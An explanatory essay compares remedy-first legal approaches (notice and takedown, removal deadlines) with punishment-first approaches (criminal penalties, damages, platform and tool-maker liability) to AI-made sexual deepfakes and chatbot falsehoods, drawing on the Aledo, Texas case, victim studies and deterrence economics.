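# Removing Harm or Punishing It: Two Approaches to AI Harms and What Each Achieves

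## Two ways for the law to answer harm done online

Image software can turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a convincing nude, known as a sexual deepfake, and a chatbot can state that a named person committed a crime that never happened. Laws against such harms aim both to remove the harm and to punish those responsible, but they differ in which aim they put first. A remedy-first approach tries to stop the harm and restore the victim's position quickly, whoever is to blame. A punishment-first approach uses prosecution, damages or fines against wrongdoers, or those who enable them, so that fewer wrongs occur.

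A case from Aledo, Texas, illustrates what each approach can do, and when. In October 2023 a high school student copied photographs of nine 14-year-old girls from their social media pages, used an AI app to turn them into fake nudes, and shared them on Snapchat. One of the girls, Elliston Berry, later campaigned with her mother, Anna McAdams, to change the law. Much of what follows comes from McAdams's evidence to a Senate committee.

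A punishment-first law has its main chance to help before an image is posted, when the threat of a penalty may deter the poster. No prosecutor acts within the first hour afterward. In Aledo, there was also no known suspect yet, because the boy was posting under an anonymous alias, according to USA Today's *Her classmate used AI to make deepfake nude images of her* (2025). A remedy-first law can help at that stage, since a platform can delete an image without knowing who posted it, but no such law applied there. McAdams told senators in *Testimony of Mrs. Anna McAdams* (2024) that everyone in the girls' social group had seen the pictures within 24 hours.

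The school found the boy by the end of the first week, when its technical staff caught him going back to his account during a school lockdown. Over the following months, Parker County charged him with a misdemeanour and gave him probation. His record will disappear when he turns 18. But the pictures stayed up. McAdams said that Snapchat had answered neither her requests nor a warrant from the sheriff's department. The company took the accounts down after eight and a half months, when Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted it.

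The school took a week to find the offender, and the platform took most of a year to delete his accounts, which does not fit the usual picture of quick removal and slow justice. Neither approach could have replaced the other, because catching the boy did not take anything offline, and deleting the accounts on the first morning would not have told nine families who had done this to their daughters.

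Here, "remedy" means stopping a harm and undoing it, and damages count as punishment. Lawyers use the word more broadly, for almost anything a court can grant the winner of a civil case, including money. The headings of the US Copyright Act, as listed in the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, put "damages and profits" among the remedies, next to injunctions, and give criminal offences a separate section.

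### Whom a rule can act on

A legislature responding to a case like Aledo can target the maker of the image, the poster, the platform that stores or shows it, the search engine that leads strangers to it, and the provider of the tool that made it. In Aledo one boy was both maker and poster, but the two can easily be different people. In a British case, the composer Alex Woolf put clothed photographs of 15 women on Reddit, asked other users to paste the faces onto the bodies of pornographic actresses, and then posted the results on adult sites, as the BBC reported in *Composer Alex Woolf posted stolen pictures on porn sites*. In the hearing published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Take It Down* (2025), Andrea Powell, an advocate for victims of sexual exploitation, gave senators a longer list that included the app stores, which earn money from the apps.

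Remedy-first rules mostly apply to platforms and search engines, because they control access to the copies. A platform can delete the file, while a search engine can only remove the link, which leaves the page up. Punishment can apply to everyone on the list, but removal is a poor fit for the tool provider, which may hold no copy of the image. A rule aimed at the tool provider has to work before the image exists.

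### Notice and takedown, step by step

The best-known remedy-first procedure comes from copyright. When the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, copyright holders feared mass copying and internet companies feared lawsuits over what their users did. Section 512 gave the companies a safe harbour, which protects them from having to pay for their users' infringements if they meet certain conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls this a "grand bargain". A company that hosts users' material does not have to look for infringement, but it must act when a copyright owner complains.

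The procedure starts with a notice. Under Title 17 of the U.S. Code, the complainant must sign it, identify the copyrighted work, identify the infringing material well enough for the company to find it, and give contact details. The complainant must also state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, state that the notice is accurate, and declare under penalty of perjury that they have authority to act for the owner. No judge reviews the notice, and the complainant doesn't need a lawyer or a copyright registration.

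On receiving a valid notice, the company must remove the material or disable access to it "expeditiously". The statute sets no fixed deadline. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, how fast that is depends on the kind and size of the service, and large services should generally be quicker. The company must then promptly tell the user who posted the material that it has done so.

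That user can send a signed counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the material was removed by mistake or misidentification. The user must give their name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, which is a lot to ask of someone who posted anonymously. The company passes the counter-notice to the complainant and must put the material back 10 to 14 business days later, unless the complainant first reports having sued the user. A complainant who lies about the infringement, or a user who lies about the mistake, owes damages to anyone harmed by the lie.

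Ignoring a valid notice is not itself illegal, but the company loses the safe harbour for that material, and the copyright owner may then sue it. Statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss, run from $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). A company can also lose the protection more broadly, for example if it has no reasonable policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

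That happened to Cox, an internet access provider, and a jury then awarded music companies $1 billion against it. A company without a safe harbour has lost only a defence, and the other side must still prove it liable. In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the Cox verdict. The Court held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to infringement, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected that internet providers now have little reason to follow the DMCA. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, expects most providers to keep following it as an extra layer of protection.

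The procedure has spread far beyond the United States. Google received 734 notices between March 2002 and August 2005, but by June 2021 it had received more than 5 billion requests to delist pages from its search results. It handled them under DMCA formalities whatever country they came from. Erickson and Kretschmer, who reviewed the evidence in 2021, call the system a de facto global standard.

For someone in Elliston Berry's position, section 512 has two gaps. First, only the copyright owner or the owner's agent can send a notice, and the owner of a photograph is usually whoever took it. A girl whose selfie was altered by a classmate could argue infringement, since adapting a work is one of the owner's exclusive rights, but a girl in a picture taken by a friend most likely could not. Second, a notice covers only the copies it identifies. If someone uploads the image again, the owner has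 to send another notice, because section 512 imposes no "staydown" duty to keep removed material from coming back. The European Union moved towards such a duty for copyright in 2019.

### Three kinds of sanction

On the punishment side, the main differences are who brings the case and where the money goes.

The state brings criminal cases, has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can take away a person's liberty. Sentences vary widely. The Aledo boy got probation, while James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the federal Take It Down Act of 2025, got 15 years, as 404 Media reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Strahler's sentence also covered other crimes, and his conduct included threats of violence against numerous victims.

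To get civil damages, the victim has to bring and pay for a lawsuit, though the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal case and the money goes to the victim. The victim has to know whom to sue, and the defendant has to be able to pay. Criminal courts sometimes also order the offender to pay the victim. Woolf received a suspended sentence of 20 weeks and had to pay each of the women £100, according to the BBC's *I was deepfaked by my best friend*.

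Regulators usually fine companies, often for a faulty process rather than a single image, and the money normally goes to public funds. They are well suited to acting against platforms, but a teenager with an app is a poor target for them.

### Number of wrongs, harm per wrong

A simple identity helps to keep the two approaches apart:

Total harm = number of wrongs × harm per wrong

In drug policy, a public health working group in 1995 described the total harm from drugs as total use multiplied by the average harm of each unit used (quoted in Marlatt's *Harm Reduction*, 2013). A later version in the Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001) multiplies the number of users by the intensity of their use and the harm of each use.

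For online harms, it makes sense to count making and first posting an image or a false statement about someone as one wrong, and all the later viewing and copying as part of the harm of that wrong. Remedy-first then mainly reduces the harm from each wrong, because an image that vanishes after an hour reaches fewer people than one that stays up for eight months. Punishment-first mainly reduces the number of wrongs through deterrence, meaning that fear of a sanction keeps some people from committing them.

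Because the factors multiply, halving either one halves the total. Cutting both by 30 per cent has about the same effect, since 0.7 × 0.7 leaves 49 per cent of the original total.

The factors can also affect each other. The Institute of Medicine warns that making a risky activity less harmful may lead more people to do it, and its main example is driving. Drivers of safer cars do speed more, but the research it reviews generally finds fewer deaths and injuries overall. If quick removal cuts the harm of each wrong by a fraction r, the number of wrongs must grow by a fraction of more than r/(1 − r) before total harm rises. If r is one half, the number of wrongs would have to more than double. Quick removal might well reduce the number of sexual deepfakes. The Aledo boy told friends that he wanted to ruin the girls, and someone with that aim gains less from a post that disappears within an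 hour.

The identity leaves out some things that people want from the law. It omits compensation, since £100 changes neither how many women Woolf targeted nor how many strangers saw them. It also omits blame. When McAdams told the senators that "there needs to be consequences for what he did", she was partly predicting more such crimes if the law stayed lenient, but she was also saying that he deserved punishment, whether or not it deterred anyone. The identity also ignores the harm done by errors. A platform may delete a lawful picture, and a court may punish the wrong person. Some small services take material down even when they doubt the complaint, according to WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016). A full account would add that harm to the total on the left-hand side.

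### What makes an AI harm fast-moving

Three features put both factors under strain, and sexual deepfakes have all of them.

Deepfakes have become easy to make. According to USA Today, a deepfake around 2018 often took thousands of pictures of the target, so most victims were public figures, but now a few pictures are enough. Strahler used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 AI models on his phone to make over 700 illicit images, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). In a survey of 1,200 young people by Thorn, a child-safety organisation, one in 17 said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. When almost anyone can commit a wrong in minutes, a deterrent has to work on a very large number of people, many of them children who have never heard of the law.

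Copies also spread rapidly. The Aledo images reached everyone the girls knew in a day. Powell told the Senate Commerce Committee about Breeze Liu, whose former partner had made real and fake sexual images of her. The images turned up at more than 800 web addresses. Much of the harm is done before anyone can act, so a remedy that takes weeks may prevent little of it.

The makers are also hard to trace. The Aledo school found its culprit because he made a mistake, and experts told Michigan Public that prosecuting such cases is getting harder. A penalty deters people only to the extent that they expect to face it. Tracing is not a problem for every AI harm. When a chatbot makes up a crime, everyone knows which company runs it, but it is hard to decide what that company owes.

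Most laws mix the two approaches. Section 512 lets a copyright owner obtain a subpoena that forces a platform to identify the poster, which is a first step towards suing. The Take It Down Act combines prison terms with a duty on platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, as The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* (2025) explains, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), an article on drug use and other risky behaviour, treats discouraging an act and reducing its harm as strategies that policy can combine. In practice the two sometimes conflict, because a victim wants every copy of the image deleted immediately, while an investigator needs the account, messages and upload records preserved until trial.

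## The case for removing harmful material first

Convicting the person who posted a sexual image does not take the image down. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) notes that when an offender faces legal consequences in the United States, no mechanism ensures that anyone finds and removes the copies. People who want the law to put removal first point to this gap and argue that an intimate image does more harm the longer it stays up, since more people see it and some save it, and that a platform can stop this long before a court could.

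Victims describe a harm that doesn't end. McGlynn (2020) and her co-authors used interviews in Britain, Australia and New Zealand to identify five kinds of harm, including one they named "constancy". The pictures remain available to anyone who looks for them, and interviewees experienced each new viewing as another act of abuse.

Removal also works when nobody knows who the wrongdoer is. One American woman found her intimate photographs on Reddit, 4chan and Telegram, while someone was messaging people in her life through Instagram. According to Qiwei and colleagues, her lawyer needed almost seven weeks and lawsuits in more than one state to learn who was sending the messages. Anonymity is less of an obstacle in older kinds of image abuse. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a paper on how investigators gather evidence in such cases, lists partners and former partners as the most common perpetrators,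 and a victim can often guess who had the original photograph. With a deepfake, the suspects include anyone who could see the victim's social media pages.

A lawsuit may not help even when the wrongdoer is known, because that person may live abroad or have no money. Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues in *Content Moderation Remedies* (2021) that courts are usually the wrong place to deal with online violations, although he calls them the gold standard for deciding whether content is lawful. Harm can build up while a case is pending, the case often costs more than the dispute is worth, and the court may have no jurisdiction over the people involved. He gives no figures for these claims. He adds that a lawsuit can draw attention to what the victim wants forgotten, and quotes an appeals court on a man who sued Google over a search result containing the words "indecency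 with a child". The man lost, and the top results for his name were then about the lawsuit.

### What victims ask for

*‘Devastating, like it broke me’*, McGlynn's report on the New Zealand part of the three-country research, draws on interviews with 25 victims. Few had gone to the police, but all wanted recognition of the harm. The team interviewed 75 victims in total, 25 in each country, and in every country their key priority was to get the images removed. Many cared more about regaining control of their pictures and their lives than about punishing anyone. One woman's former boyfriend had uploaded pictures of her to pornography sites. She was not much concerned whether he went to prison, but she wanted the pictures to stop reappearing so that she could get on with her life. Others did want some punishment, though often short of prison, and some wanted an apology or a chance to tell the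 offender what he had done to them.

Qiwei and colleagues interviewed 13 people in the United States between April and August 2025 who had reported images to platforms to get them removed and to stop the perpetrator from doing more. The interviewees stressed that removal helps only if it comes quickly. Tumblr left one woman's photograph up for two weeks, and by then other people had downloaded it and spread it to other sites. "There was no coming back from that," she said. She wanted platforms to hide a reported image at once and review it afterwards.

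Another participant had used the copyright procedure to get images removed, and wanted a similar one based on consent instead of ownership. The complainant would sign a statement that they appear in the image and did not consent, and would not need to show that they own it. The poster would still have a chance to reply. Under such a rule, the girl in a friend's photograph, who cannot use section 512, could request its removal.

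Neither set of interviews is a random sample. Qiwei and colleagues looked for people who had at least started to report an image to a platform, and such people are likely to care about removal. *Understanding Help-Seeking and Help-Giving* (2024), a study of people who turn to Reddit for help with image abuse, notes that few victims go to either the police or the platforms. A remedy that depends on a complaint therefore won't help many of the people whom prosecution also doesn't help. In one survey that Qiwei and colleagues cite, fewer than 30 per cent of the adults who had reported an image to the police found it helpful.

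The interviews do support putting removal first. Glitch, a British charity that wants much more than removal, makes the same point in *Non-criminal redress for intimate image abuse victim-survivors*. It proposes a government-funded scheme of redress outside the criminal courts, but accepts that the image has to come down before such redress can work.

### How much a deadline can still prevent

The value of a deadline depends on how quickly people lose interest in a post. Suppose that new views halve every h hours. The share of all views still to come after T hours is then

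2^(−T/h)

and this is the most that removal at time T can prevent. If h is 20 hours, for example, half the views are still to come after 20 hours and a quarter after 40.

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, list half-lives for posts on several platforms, taken from an empirical survey. Putting five of them into the formula gives these shares of views still to come:

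| Platform | Half-life | After 1 hour | After 24 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (now X) | 24 minutes | 18% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 67% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 97% | 44% | 19% |
| LinkedIn | 24 hours | 97% | 50% | 25% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | over 99% | 92% | 85% |

The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove a reported intimate image. On Twitter, that is 120 half-lives, so removal at the deadline prevents almost no views. On Instagram it is 2.4 half-lives, and removal can still prevent 19 per cent of views. On YouTube it is less than a quarter of one half-life, and removal can prevent 85 per cent. These half-lives describe social media posts in general, and an intimate image of a classmate may well spread at a different rate.

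In the formula, T starts when the image is posted, but the Act's 48 hours start when the victim reports it. If someone takes a day to discover an image on Instagram, a platform that uses its full 48 hours removes it 72 hours after posting and prevents only 8 per cent of the views.

The same numbers show what share of postings a penalty would have to prevent to match removal. If harm is proportional to views, removing every Instagram image after 48 hours does as much good as a penalty that prevents 19 per cent of postings. For removal within an hour, the figure rises to 97 per cent. The argument for removal first is therefore much weaker if removal is slow, and platforms' actual speed needs to be measured.

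### When one post leads to others

On these figures, even a 24-hour deadline looks useless on Twitter. Schneider and Rizoiu reached a more hopeful conclusion because they modelled how posts lead to other posts and made a different assumption about how interest in a post fades.

In the halving formula, interest keeps falling at a constant percentage rate. In their model it falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, so that a post has a long tail of late responses. The rate of new responses at time t is proportional to

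(t + c)^−(1 + θ)

where c is a short waiting time before anyone reacts, which they set at 30 seconds, and θ (theta) measures how fast people forget. It follows that the share of direct follow-on posts still to come at time T is

(c / (c + T))^θ

For a half-life of 24 minutes, θ is about 0.18. The share of responses still to come is then 24 per cent after one day and 21 per cent after two, whereas the halving formula gave almost nothing. Both curves have the same half-life, but it describes only the first half of the responses, and the curves differ greatly after that.

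The other part of the model is the chain reaction. Let n be the number of further harmful posts that one harmful post directly produces if nobody intervenes. It works like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. If n is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, and its expected total size, counting the first post, is 1/(1 − n). If a platform removes every post in the chain after a fixed delay, each produces a smaller number, m, and the total shrinks to 1/(1 − m). The fraction of harm avoided is therefore

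(n − m) / (1 − m)

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted this model to two sets of Twitter posts from the second half of 2022. One had 479,051 posts with the hashtag #climatescam, and the other had 278,899 with #americafirst or a close variant. For #climatescam the median n was 0.75, which gives an expected chain of four posts. At the median half-life of about seven and a half minutes, about 14 per cent of the direct follow-on posts are still to come after 24 hours. Removal at that point lowers n only from 0.75 to about 0.65, but it shortens the chain from 4 posts to about 2.8 and reduces the harm by 29 per cent, because each post prevented would have led to others.

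For #americafirst the median n was only 0.44, and the same deadline reduced harm by 13 per cent. To reduce harm by 20 per cent, a platform would have to remove #americafirst posts within about two and a quarter hours, but it could take more than a day to remove #climatescam posts. Interest in a typical #climatescam post faded faster, yet late removal reduced harm more because the posts were more contagious. The paper therefore finds some value in a 24-hour deadline, which it attributes to the European Union's Digital Services Act, even on the fastest platform. It suggests that people who flag content should concentrate on posts with n above 0.8.

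Schneider and Rizoiu calculated these figures without observing what happened when a platform removed anything. They also assumed that every harmful follow-on post comes down after the same delay as the first. This is optimistic for an intimate image, which can move to a pornography site that ignores complaints or into a private chat where no moderator sees it. Political hashtags may also be a poor guide to how teenagers share nude pictures. The general point about late responses seems more reliable than the percentages.

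### What a count of early views leaves out

Even the slow-fading curve measures only the responses a post gets on one platform. Someone who downloads the image can post it again next month, and the new copy will have its own half-life. Removing the first copy early therefore prevents some later copies, a benefit the halving formula leaves out. The formula also leaves out people who find the post through a search engine. Interest in the original post may have died within a day, but a link in the search results for the victim's name can lead an employer or a new partner to it years later.

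The formula also counts every view equally. For many victims, one view by a parent or a colleague matters more than a thousand by strangers, and removal can still prevent that one view after most of the strangers have seen the picture. If constancy is as large a part of the harm as the interviews suggest, victims also get relief from knowing that the picture is no longer there to find.

The formula overstates what removal achieves if people have already saved the image, because deleting one post stops only the views of that post. In Aledo, the views that mattered most came on the first day. A 48-hour deadline would have done little about those, though it would have spared the girls most of the months that followed.

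### Options short of removal

Removal is the usual remedy, but platforms have many others. In May 2019 a supporter of President Trump posted a slowed-down video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem drunk. YouTube removed it, Twitter left it up, and Facebook left it up but warned users who were about to share it. Goldman uses the case to introduce about three dozen measures, each used by at least one service.

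Some of the remedies Goldman lists apply to the item itself. A platform can suspend it temporarily, remove the offending part, put a warning in front of it, or add other information beside it. Others apply to the account, from removing a verification badge to closing the account permanently. A large group makes material harder to find. The platform can leave it out of search results, stop recommending it, block resharing, or show it only to logged-in users. Platforms that pay their users can also withhold the money. Goldman's last group is miscellaneous and includes warnings, reports to the police, blocklists shared by several companies, and apologies.

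He wants platforms to use this range because removal has drawbacks. It can destroy evidence, and he cites research in which some victims of harassment were worse off once the proof was gone. It also breaks up the discussion around a post, and closing an account takes down its owner's harmless posts as well. He would match the measure to how serious the violation is and how sure the platform is that it occurred. He thinks removal should be automatic above some level of seriousness, and his clearest case is child sexual abuse material, which a moderator can usually recognise from the file alone.

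Sexual deepfakes belong near that end of the scale because most of the milder measures do little for the person in the picture. A label that would correct a false statement leaves a fake nude on view. The harder problem is that a moderator often cannot tell from an image whether the adult in it consented. Suspension handles this uncertainty fairly well. The platform hides the image as soon as someone complains, keeps a copy, and then decides whether to remove it, which is what the woman whose picture stayed on Tumblr was asking for. The copy also preserves evidence for investigators, though a false complaint hides a lawful picture for a while.

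Goldman's milder measures make more sense when the material accuses someone of an invented crime. The platform often lacks the information to judge whether the accusation is true, and a correction or a warning can reach the people who would otherwise believe it.

### The poster who comes back

Removal by itself does nothing to stop the poster from trying again, and victims complain about this. In several of the cases that Qiwei and colleagues studied, the platform took down the image but left the poster free to continue. One participant had reported an account that impersonated them and used their stolen erotic photographs. Instagram disabled the account for three days, which the participant called a "slap on the wrist". When a determined offender can produce new images by the hundred, as Strahler did, a victim who can only send notices cannot keep up.

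Platforms can act against accounts as well as images. Goldman borrows a scheme from the regulation scholar John Braithwaite, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves to harsher sanctions only when milder ones fail. On a platform, this might mean a warning, then a suspension, then a permanent ban. Action against an account can be fast. When a man was threatening a teenager on Discord, a chat service, she reported him to her group's volunteer moderator, also a teenager, who removed him within a few hours. But Goldman concedes that escalation works only on people who want to stay. It fails against someone who posts once and leaves, or who comes back under a new name.

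Platforms can also protect the victim without knowing who posted the material. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok on X, found that most of the confirmed conversations targeted a single person, and it calls for ways to detect repeated targeting of the same person. Platforms can also share hashes, short codes that identify copies of a known image, to catch the image when someone reposts it from a new account. These hashes won't match a new deepfake of the same woman, because that is a different file.

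These measures answer only part of the objection. Someone who keeps making new images under new names will stop only if he loses interest, loses the tools or fears the consequences, and removal affects only his interest. Supporters of removal first can accept this and still want the image taken down today, with prosecution to follow.

The threat of prosecution is sometimes the quickest way to get an image taken down. A British woman in the three-country interviews discovered that her former boyfriend had posted faked pornography of her online under her real name. A police officer phoned him and told him to take it down or have his computers searched. She thought the threat was a bluff, but the pictures were gone in about 20 minutes. The officer could make the call only because she knew who had posted them.

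## The case for punishing wrongdoers first

The officer's call worked because the former boyfriend feared what would happen if he left the pictures up. People who think the law should put punishment first want more offenders to feel that fear before they post anything. They object that removal comes only after the wrong is done and leaves the victim to bear the consequences.

In *Criminalizing Revenge Porn*, law professors Citron and Franks (2014) made this case when few American laws banned publishing someone's intimate images without consent. A woman they call Jane let her boyfriend photograph her naked because he promised to keep the picture private. After they broke up, he posted it with her contact details. Strangers phoned and wrote to her, many wanting sex, and she stayed away from work for days. Police told her he had not broken the state's harassment law, because it covered only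 repeated acts and he had posted once.

Quick removal would have spared Jane some of the calls, but it would not have compensated her for any lost wages or penalized the man. Damages can cover such losses. A federal judge in Hawaii awarded $425,000 to a woman whose former boyfriend had put her nude photographs and contact details on 23 adult websites.

Removal may depend on the threat of punishment. Citron and Franks note that sites devoted to such pictures often ignore removal requests because the operators know that most victims cannot afford a lawyer. California charged one operator, Kevin Bollaert, with extortion. According to prosecutors, he sent people who complained to another site he ran, which charged up to $350 to take a picture down.

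Citron and Franks also want to use the law to publicly condemn wrongdoing. In their view, whether an act should be a crime depends on how serious the harm is and whether it falls on society as well as the victim. They consider publishing these images a form of sexual abuse, and think copyright law wrongly treats the harm as a matter of property. A conviction gives the victim the kind of recognition that McGlynn's interviewees in New Zealand wanted, while a platform can delete a picture without admitting that anyone did anything wrong.

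Supporters of punishing wrongdoers first concede that most victims want removal above all else. But they think the law should try hardest to stop the first posting, because a picture that one site deletes may already have spread to others.

### When a penalty deters

The economic version of the argument comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker treats crime as a choice like any other. People commit an offence if they expect to get more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. For someone who simply weighs the average outcome, a penalty deters when

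p × f > g

where p is the chance of being caught and punished, f is the cost of the sanction to the offender, and g is the gain from the offence. Becker puts prison into the same units by counting lost earnings and the value that the offender places on freedom.

Suppose a man values posting a fake nude of a colleague at $200 and would pay $10,000 to avoid the sanction. If he has a 1 per cent chance of being caught, the expected cost is $100, so he posts it. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected cost is $500, so he doesn't. To deter him, the sanction would have to cost him more than $20,000 at a 1 per cent chance of being caught, or more than $4,000 at 5 per cent.

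Other people would gain more or less than $200. Raising the expected cost from $100 to $500 deters everyone whose gain is between those amounts, so a law can prevent many wrongs even if it doesn't stop the most determined offenders. Here p is the perceived chance, so it is zero for a teenager who has never heard of the law.

The same reasoning applies to companies, which can often prevent harm by taking care. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, defines the best level of care as the one that minimises

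cost of care + probability of harm × size of harm

A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent harm whenever prevention costs less than the harm itself. Suppose a filter would cost the maker of an image tool $1 million a year and prevent 500 sexual deepfakes, each doing $10,000 of harm. A company liable for the full $5 million would buy the filter. If its only duty were to delete the copies that victims reported, it would skip the filter and save the $1 million.

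### Why certainty matters more than severity

In Becker's inequality, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the sanction. People with experience of the courts have long believed that the chance matters more. Becker concluded that if they are right, offenders must on balance like risk. A 1 per cent chance of losing $50,000 and a 5 per cent chance of losing $10,000 both have an expected cost of $500. People who like risk would rather take the 1 per cent chance, so the 5 per cent chance deters them more. The reverse is true of people who dislike risk.

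In *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence, the criminologist Nagin offers explanations that do not assume offenders like taking risks. People who are arrested can lose their job or their family's respect, whatever sentence follows. Longer sentences also have diminishing returns, since the prospect of some punishment may frighten a person much more than a fifteenth year in prison on top of fourteen. Criminals also know little about the sanctions for specific crimes, according to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency.

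Several of the studies that Nagin finds most convincing examine the severity of punishment. In Florida, young people face much harsher punishment once they turn 18, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect. California's "three strikes" law did deter crime, with arrest rates about 20 per cent lower among people who faced 25 years or more for another serious crime than among similar people who did not. However, the cost of such long imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

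To deter people, a penalty has to be something they want to avoid. In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment, but not that being caught is enough by itself.

Nagin's evidence that the certainty of being caught deters crime comes mostly from street policing, and it may not apply online. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose presence discourages would-be offenders, more than by solving crimes afterward. Someone making a deepfake in a bedroom does not pass a police patrol, so in this respect the offence looks more like fraud than robbery. The closest equivalent to a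 sentinel would be an image tool that refuses the request or a platform that checks the upload.

Nagin also points out that the chance of punishment is a product of several probabilities. With invented figures for image abuse, suppose that a third of victims go to the police, the police investigate half of those cases and identify the offender in half of the cases they investigate, and 60 per cent of the people they identify receive a punishment. Then

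1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.6 = 5 per cent

If the police can identify only one offender in ten, the result falls to 1 per cent. In the earlier example, that drop is enough to make the man post when he otherwise would not have. Longer sentences for the few people whom courts convict do not help the police identify more offenders.

The severity of a penalty can, however, affect the certainty of punishment. Holly Jacobs, whose nude pictures appeared on hundreds of sites, got Florida prosecutors to charge her former boyfriend with a misdemeanour. Investigators had traced one post to his internet address, but he said that someone had hacked him, so they needed to search his computer. According to Citron and Franks, prosecutors decided they could not justify seeking a warrant for a misdemeanour and dropped the case. If the offence had carried a heavier penalty, they might have got the evidence they needed.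 *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge Blog, 2025) criticises most work on deterrence for missing how certainty, severity and speed interact, and the Jacobs case is one example of such an interaction.

Governments still have a financial reason to choose severity. Becker observes that raising the chance of conviction requires spending on police and courts, while convicting fewer people but sentencing them more harshly seems to keep the expected punishment the same for less money. He thought this pressure explained the severe punishments and low conviction rates of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A legislature worried about deepfakes can likewise double the maximum sentence far more cheaply than it can double the number of investigators.

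### People who cannot pay and people nobody can find

Damages deter only people who have assets to lose. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm treats the liability as $30,000, because a court cannot collect the rest. Shavell shows that such people, whom lawyers call "judgment proof", take too little care and engage too often in risky activities.

Other wrongdoers escape because nobody identifies or sues them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, separate the two problems. Being hard to find reduces expected liability by a percentage, while being poor puts a ceiling on it. For a person with assets A who causes harm H, the expected payment is

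p × H, or p × A if A is smaller than H

Higher damages can make up for a low chance of being caught. If courts reach only one offender in 20, they can in principle multiply the damages by 20, so a harm of $10,000 leads to an award of $200,000 and an expected payment of $10,000. But if the man who values his post at $200 has only $3,000, a 5 per cent chance of being caught makes his expected payment at most $150, however much the court awards. That is less than the post is worth to him, so he still posts it.

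This is why Citron and Franks prefer criminal law to civil suits. They quote the lawyer Erica Johnstone, who says that people with nothing to lose in a lawsuit still fear a permanent criminal record. Shavell also lists criminal liability, and prison in particular, as an answer to the judgment-proof problem. But prison is expensive. Becker argues that a fine moves money from the offender to the public at little net cost, whereas prison hurts the offender and makes everyone else pay for guards and buildings.

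Criminal law doesn't solve the other problem, that victims can't sue someone unknown, because the state can't imprison an unknown person either. Citron and Franks were writing mainly about former partners, whom victims could often name. Sexual deepfakes have widened the range of possible suspects, which weakens their case for criminal penalties as a deterrent but not as a way to condemn the conduct.

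### Making platforms and tool makers pay

If a wrongdoer is poor or anonymous, the law can hold someone connected to them liable. Shavell suggests extending liability to other parties, and says this reduces risk to the extent that those parties have assets at stake and can control what the wrongdoer does. American law already does this offline. Lichtman (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, gives the examples of bars that serve a drunk driver and owners who lend a car to someone who causes an accident.

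Platforms often have both the money and the control. In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2025) model a platform that connects users with firms, some of them harmful. If the harmful firms can pay for all the damage they do, making the platform liable adds nothing. If they can't, the platform should sometimes pay the remainder, which in Shavell's example would be $70,000. The platform then has a reason to check firms, block the harmful ones and charge more for access. Someone who posts a fake nude from a free account pays no access charge, so for sexual deepfakes the benefit would have to come mainly from checking and blocking.

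The argument for making tool makers liable is that they can act before the image exists, but they may be judgment proof too. If the company in the earlier example had only $600,000 in assets, it would not spend $1 million on a filter to avoid a $5 million liability.

A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it took too little care, reduces this problem. Shavell finds that even a company with assets smaller than the harm may take proper care, because doing so frees it from liability altogether. However, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that a careless company can also escape liability by showing that the harm would have happened anyway. The maker of a nudification tool, which turns ordinary photographs into nude or sexualised ones, could argue that the user would have gone to a competitor. Strahler, for example, used dozens of AI platforms.

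Regulators can order safety measures without waiting for a lawsuit, but they may not know which measures are worthwhile. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) weighs these weaknesses and concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. For example, a tool maker might have to install a filter and also pay damages for harms that the regulator failed to foresee.

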